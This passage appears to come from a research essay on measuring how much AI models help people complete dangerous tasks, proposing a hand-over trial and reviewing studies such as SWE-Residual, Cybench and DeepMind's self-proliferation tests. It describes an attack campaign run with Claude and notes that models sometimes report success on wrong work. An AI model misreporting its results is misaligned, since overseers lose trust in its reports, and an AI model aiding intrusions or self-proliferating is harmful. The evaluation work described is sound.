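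There was no control group either. We don't know how many of the 30 organisations these attackers would have entered without Claude, or how many Claude would have entered if the operators had approved everything automatically. The handful of confirmed successes can't be compared with the 65% in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because these were real organisations with their own defences and Anthropic intervened during the campaign. The attackers were also well funded and professionally organised. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale, but this campaign doesn't show whether they would know which of Claude's claims to check.

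## What experiment would measure completion directly?

To find out whether people finish what a model starts, researchers could give people a model's unfinished work and count how many of them finish it. They would choose a task with a clear test of success and run a model on it alone many times. Whenever a run failed, they would save everything it had produced, including its files, its notes and any access it had gained. They would then randomly assign people to one of three starting points:

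- a failed attempt by the model
- a blank page
- correct work that goes equally far

Everyone would have the same tools and the same amount of time. In the simplest version, nobody would have live access to a model, so participants would have to make any repairs themselves.

This design would randomly assign who starts at step three and which work they start from. Those who start from the model's work should then be as capable as those who start from correct work, so their conditional completion rates would be safe to compare.

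### What would each comparison show?

Suppose that 5% of people finish from a blank page, 15% from the model's failed attempt and 40% from the correct work. (These figures are invented.)

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work and blank page | 35 points | The value of a head start with no errors in it |
| Correct work and failed attempt | 25 points | The cost of the model's errors |
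| Failed attempt and blank page | 10 points | The net value of the model's work |

The net value is the benefit of the head start minus the harm from the errors (35 − 25 = 10). It could be negative, because someone starting from scratch has more to do but isn't misled by those errors.

The net value is the best measure of how dangerous the model's unfinished work is today. The other two comparisons help to predict how dangerous a better model would be. If the model's errors lowered the share of people who finished by 25 percentage points, the danger could rise quickly as models made fewer errors. But if only 7% of people finished even from correct work, the remaining steps would be the main barrier, and removing the model's errors would make little difference.

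People who start from a failed attempt have to both find the errors and fix them. A fourth group could start from the same attempt with the errors marked, to separate the two tasks. If this group did almost as well as the people with correct work, finding the errors would be the hard part. The researchers could also restart the model from each saved attempt to see whether people contribute anything that another try by the model wouldn't. Yu and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this because it had only one autonomous run.

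To produce the correct work, an expert would fix the errors in the model's attempt without doing any of the later steps. This is straightforward for a wrong quantity, but adding a missing step both corrects the attempt and advances it, so the researchers would need a rule for omissions before they started.

The experimenters would also have to decide what to tell participants about the model's attempt. People who know that it failed will look for the fault, which they may not do if they think the work is finished. Real users could be in either position, because models sometimes give up and sometimes report success on work that is wrong.

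Finally, the trial would need many saved attempts. If 200 people all received the same one, the result would mostly show how hard that particular attempt was to repair.

### Has anyone run this experiment?

No one appears to have run an experiment that directly measures whether people finish what a model starts in security or biology. Gupta and colleagues studied the reverse, having people start plans themselves and then revise them with a model. Their design also had no group that spent a second day revising without a model, so the extra day could explain part of any improvement.

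The closest match uses AI agents in place of people. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 failed attempts at programming and system administration tasks. In each one, an agent had submitted its work as complete, but it failed hidden tests. They gave five other models the original request and the failed attempt, without telling them that it had failed. They also ran these models on the same tasks from a clean start. The table shows the results for the larger of their two sets of tasks.

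| Model | Success from a clean start | Success from a failed attempt | Share of failures with exactly the same tests still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

Every model did worse with the earlier, unfinished work than without it, even though the typical failed attempt passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. By the measure in the invented example, that work had negative net value.

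Li and colleagues attribute this to "acceptance bias", in which the agent treats the inherited work as defining what is left to do and doesn't check that work against the request. The agents always inspected the earlier changes and could have discarded them and started again, but none did. When the earlier agent had wrongly left a file alone, the agents changed that file in only 7% to 15% of the runs that began with the failed attempt, compared with 40% to 48% of their clean runs.

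GPT-6-Sol was better at finding faults. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, it named the defect and tried to repair it, while three of the other models did so in at most 2 of 30. It still scored 32 points lower than it did from a clean start, so it had trouble fixing errors as well as finding them.

The study had no group that started from correct but unfinished work. People may also behave differently from these agents, perhaps distrusting a stranger's work more and starting over sooner. But Li and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which human developers who reused existing work also stayed too close to it.

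*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) provides some evidence about people, using a harmless task. In it, Do, Mirani and colleagues asked 30 novices to write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Each person described one video from scratch, two from a poor AI draft and two from a better one. On the easier videos, they took about 38 minutes from scratch, 30 with a poor draft and 14 with a better one.

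Even a poor draft saved people time, whereas failed code made the agents less successful. But an audio description has no pass mark, and the novices decided for themselves when they were done, so they may have saved some of that time by accepting a flawed draft too soon. Do and colleagues found that people held on to the draft's wording and didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies. Of the 664 descriptions that people deleted from the poor drafts, 83% repeated something nearby and only 19 were wrong. A fatal error in a laboratory protocol is often harder to notice than repetition.

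Starting from a draft also might not save time. Do and colleagues point to machine translation research in which correcting a poor draft could take more effort than translating from scratch.

Records of ordinary work can't replace the experiment. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett studied code that AI agents had contributed to popular open-source projects. When that code was later fixed, the same agent submitted the fix in 69.6% of cases and a person did in 27.4%. These figures show who submitted the fixes, but not how many people would succeed if they tried, because the records leave out people who looked for a fault and missed it. A person may also have told the agent what to fix.

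### Counting the help that a stalled model needs

Two methods from 2024 measured how much help a model needed to get past the point where it failed. In both, the model continued the task after receiving help.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed one of them for their tests of dangerous capabilities. When a model couldn't complete a task, it proposed several next steps and an expert chose one. The researchers counted this help in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one out of eight provides 3 bits (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

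In a hypothetical task with ten steps, the model can do seven alone. At each of the other three, it proposes eight options and the expert picks one, which counts as 3 bits per choice, or 9 bits in total. If only one option would work at each step, a model choosing at random would get through all three steps once in 512 tries (8 × 8 × 8). If two options would work at each step, it would get through once in 64 tries (4 × 4 × 4), and the expert would need to provide only 6 bits. Counting 3 bits for every choice can therefore overstate how much help the model needed.

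A total of 9 bits would be worrying for a hacking task, because someone could run the model 512 times without an expert and have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Nobody could do the same with a laboratory protocol that takes a week to test.

The count also doesn't measure how hard the choice is. Picking the right option out of eight provides 3 bits whether that option is obvious or takes twenty years of experience to recognize. A simple way to learn how hard the choices are would be to replace the expert with novices. If novices picked correctly half the time at each of the three steps, one in eight would get the model through all three.

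Google DeepMind used the method again that year in its report on an open-weight model, *Gemma 2* (2024). It tested self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and get the resources to keep them running. Gemma 2 reached more milestones than an earlier Google model but couldn't complete even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. More recent tests, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly repeat the autonomous run and count successes and completed steps.

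The other method guides the model with questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divided 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions into subtasks. In the unguided version, the model only had to find the flag. In the guided version, it first answered questions about the steps along the way, such as which file contained a weakness, and the last question asked for the flag. The model moved on to the next question even if it got an answer wrong, and a later question could give away an earlier answer.

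| Model | Found the flag unguided | Found the flag with guidance | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

With the guidance, the average success rate across all eight models rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%, or half a challenge per model. Each model had one attempt, and the two versions had different limits on the number of actions, so small differences mean little. o1-preview solved the largest share of subtasks but found only four of the 40 flags. Even when told where to look, the models often couldn't carry out the attack. Zhang, Perry and colleagues report that no model succeeded on the hardest challenge, although the guidance named the kind of attack to use.

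Guidance occasionally made a large difference. With three attempts and a better interface, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a guided challenge that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. Without guidance, no model solved any challenge that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

Models have improved a lot since then, but some later tests still use guidance. *AgentCyberRange*, for example, also measured how much hints helped.

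Both methods show how close a model is to finishing, which is useful because a person with live access can give this kind of help. But in both, the help came from people who understood the task or already knew the answer. Neither shows what happens when the model stops for good and the person has to finish the work.

### How many people would it take?

For a comparison of two completion rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

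people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.1 squared gives 25, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 196 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which requires about 70% more people.

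| Rise in completion | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 160 |

With three starting points, a trial would need about 600 people to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 1,300 to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

Most trials so far have been much smaller. OpenAI's 2024 study had 50 people in each arm, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 and 76, and the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues had 20. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and the median size was 110 participants. With two equal arms, a study of that size could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the new rate were about 31% or higher. Three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants, so large trials are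 possible, at least for some kinds of task.

The hand-over design helps here because it can start people close to the end, where more of them will finish. In the laboratory trial, only 17% of participants succeeded at cloning, but 65% of those who reached the milestone did. Randomly chosen novices who were given the milestone would probably do worse than 65%, since the people who reached it themselves were a select group. But if around half of the novices finished, a trial with about 100 people per arm could detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

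Short tasks would further reduce the number of people needed. A trial with 600 attempts could use 100 people who each try six hacking challenges, two from each starting point. Because each person would work from every starting point, differences in skill would largely cancel out. This design wouldn't work for a task that takes eight weeks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the paper on the Los Alamos pilot, questions whether uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. It argues that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of what happened at each stage is more useful. Such a record could explain why people failed to repair a model's work. But researchers couldn't use it to distinguish a completion rate of 5% from one of 10%, and that difference could matter a great deal when deciding whether to release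 a model.

### Why is it hard to run?

The correct work is the most dangerous part of the design. For a real pathogen, an expert would have to correct a flawed protocol, and the researchers would then give the corrected version to hundreds of people. Even the results could be hazardous, because readers could learn what to check from a list of the errors that people missed. For security or commercial reasons, researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

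A harmless substitute avoids most of this danger but may be easier or harder than the real task. In the Los Alamos pilot, most people without a model finished, which left little room for a model to help. The researchers suggest making such tasks harder with obstacles like missing materials or mislabelled samples. Obstacles like these let them control the difficulty, but a mislabelled sample isn't the kind of mistake a model makes.

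The substitute task also changes the model's errors. A model was probably trained on far more text about routine laboratory work than about producing a dangerous virus, so its failed attempts at the routine task may contain fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are easier to look up. People might then repair those attempts more often than they could repair failed attempts at the dangerous task. This is less of a problem in hacking studies, because researchers can use real attack methods on an isolated practice network.

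Hacking is also much cheaper to study. Paying 600 people at the rate Yu and colleagues paid their testers would cost about $90,000, not counting staff and computers. The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per person, so 600 people would cost about $7.5 million at that rate. That estimate is probably too high, since Righetti says in his article for METR that most of the costs are fixed. He considers a shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than money.

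How hard people try may also affect the result. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proper incentives can dramatically affect performance in uplift studies. A bonus for finishing would make people less likely to give up on a confusing, half-finished protocol.

The models available to participants can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave their participants GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the model arm didn't receive the same help throughout. Saved attempts would avoid this problem, because a failed attempt stays the same however long the trial takes. But they would become outdated as newer models get further and make different mistakes.

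Righetti suggests that when policymakers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as companies release new models. A continuous hand-over trial could add each new model's failed attempts while still assigning some people to start from a blank page. It would need to keep recruiting for the blank-page group too, because last year's participants would no longer be a fair comparison as the public's skills and the information available online change.
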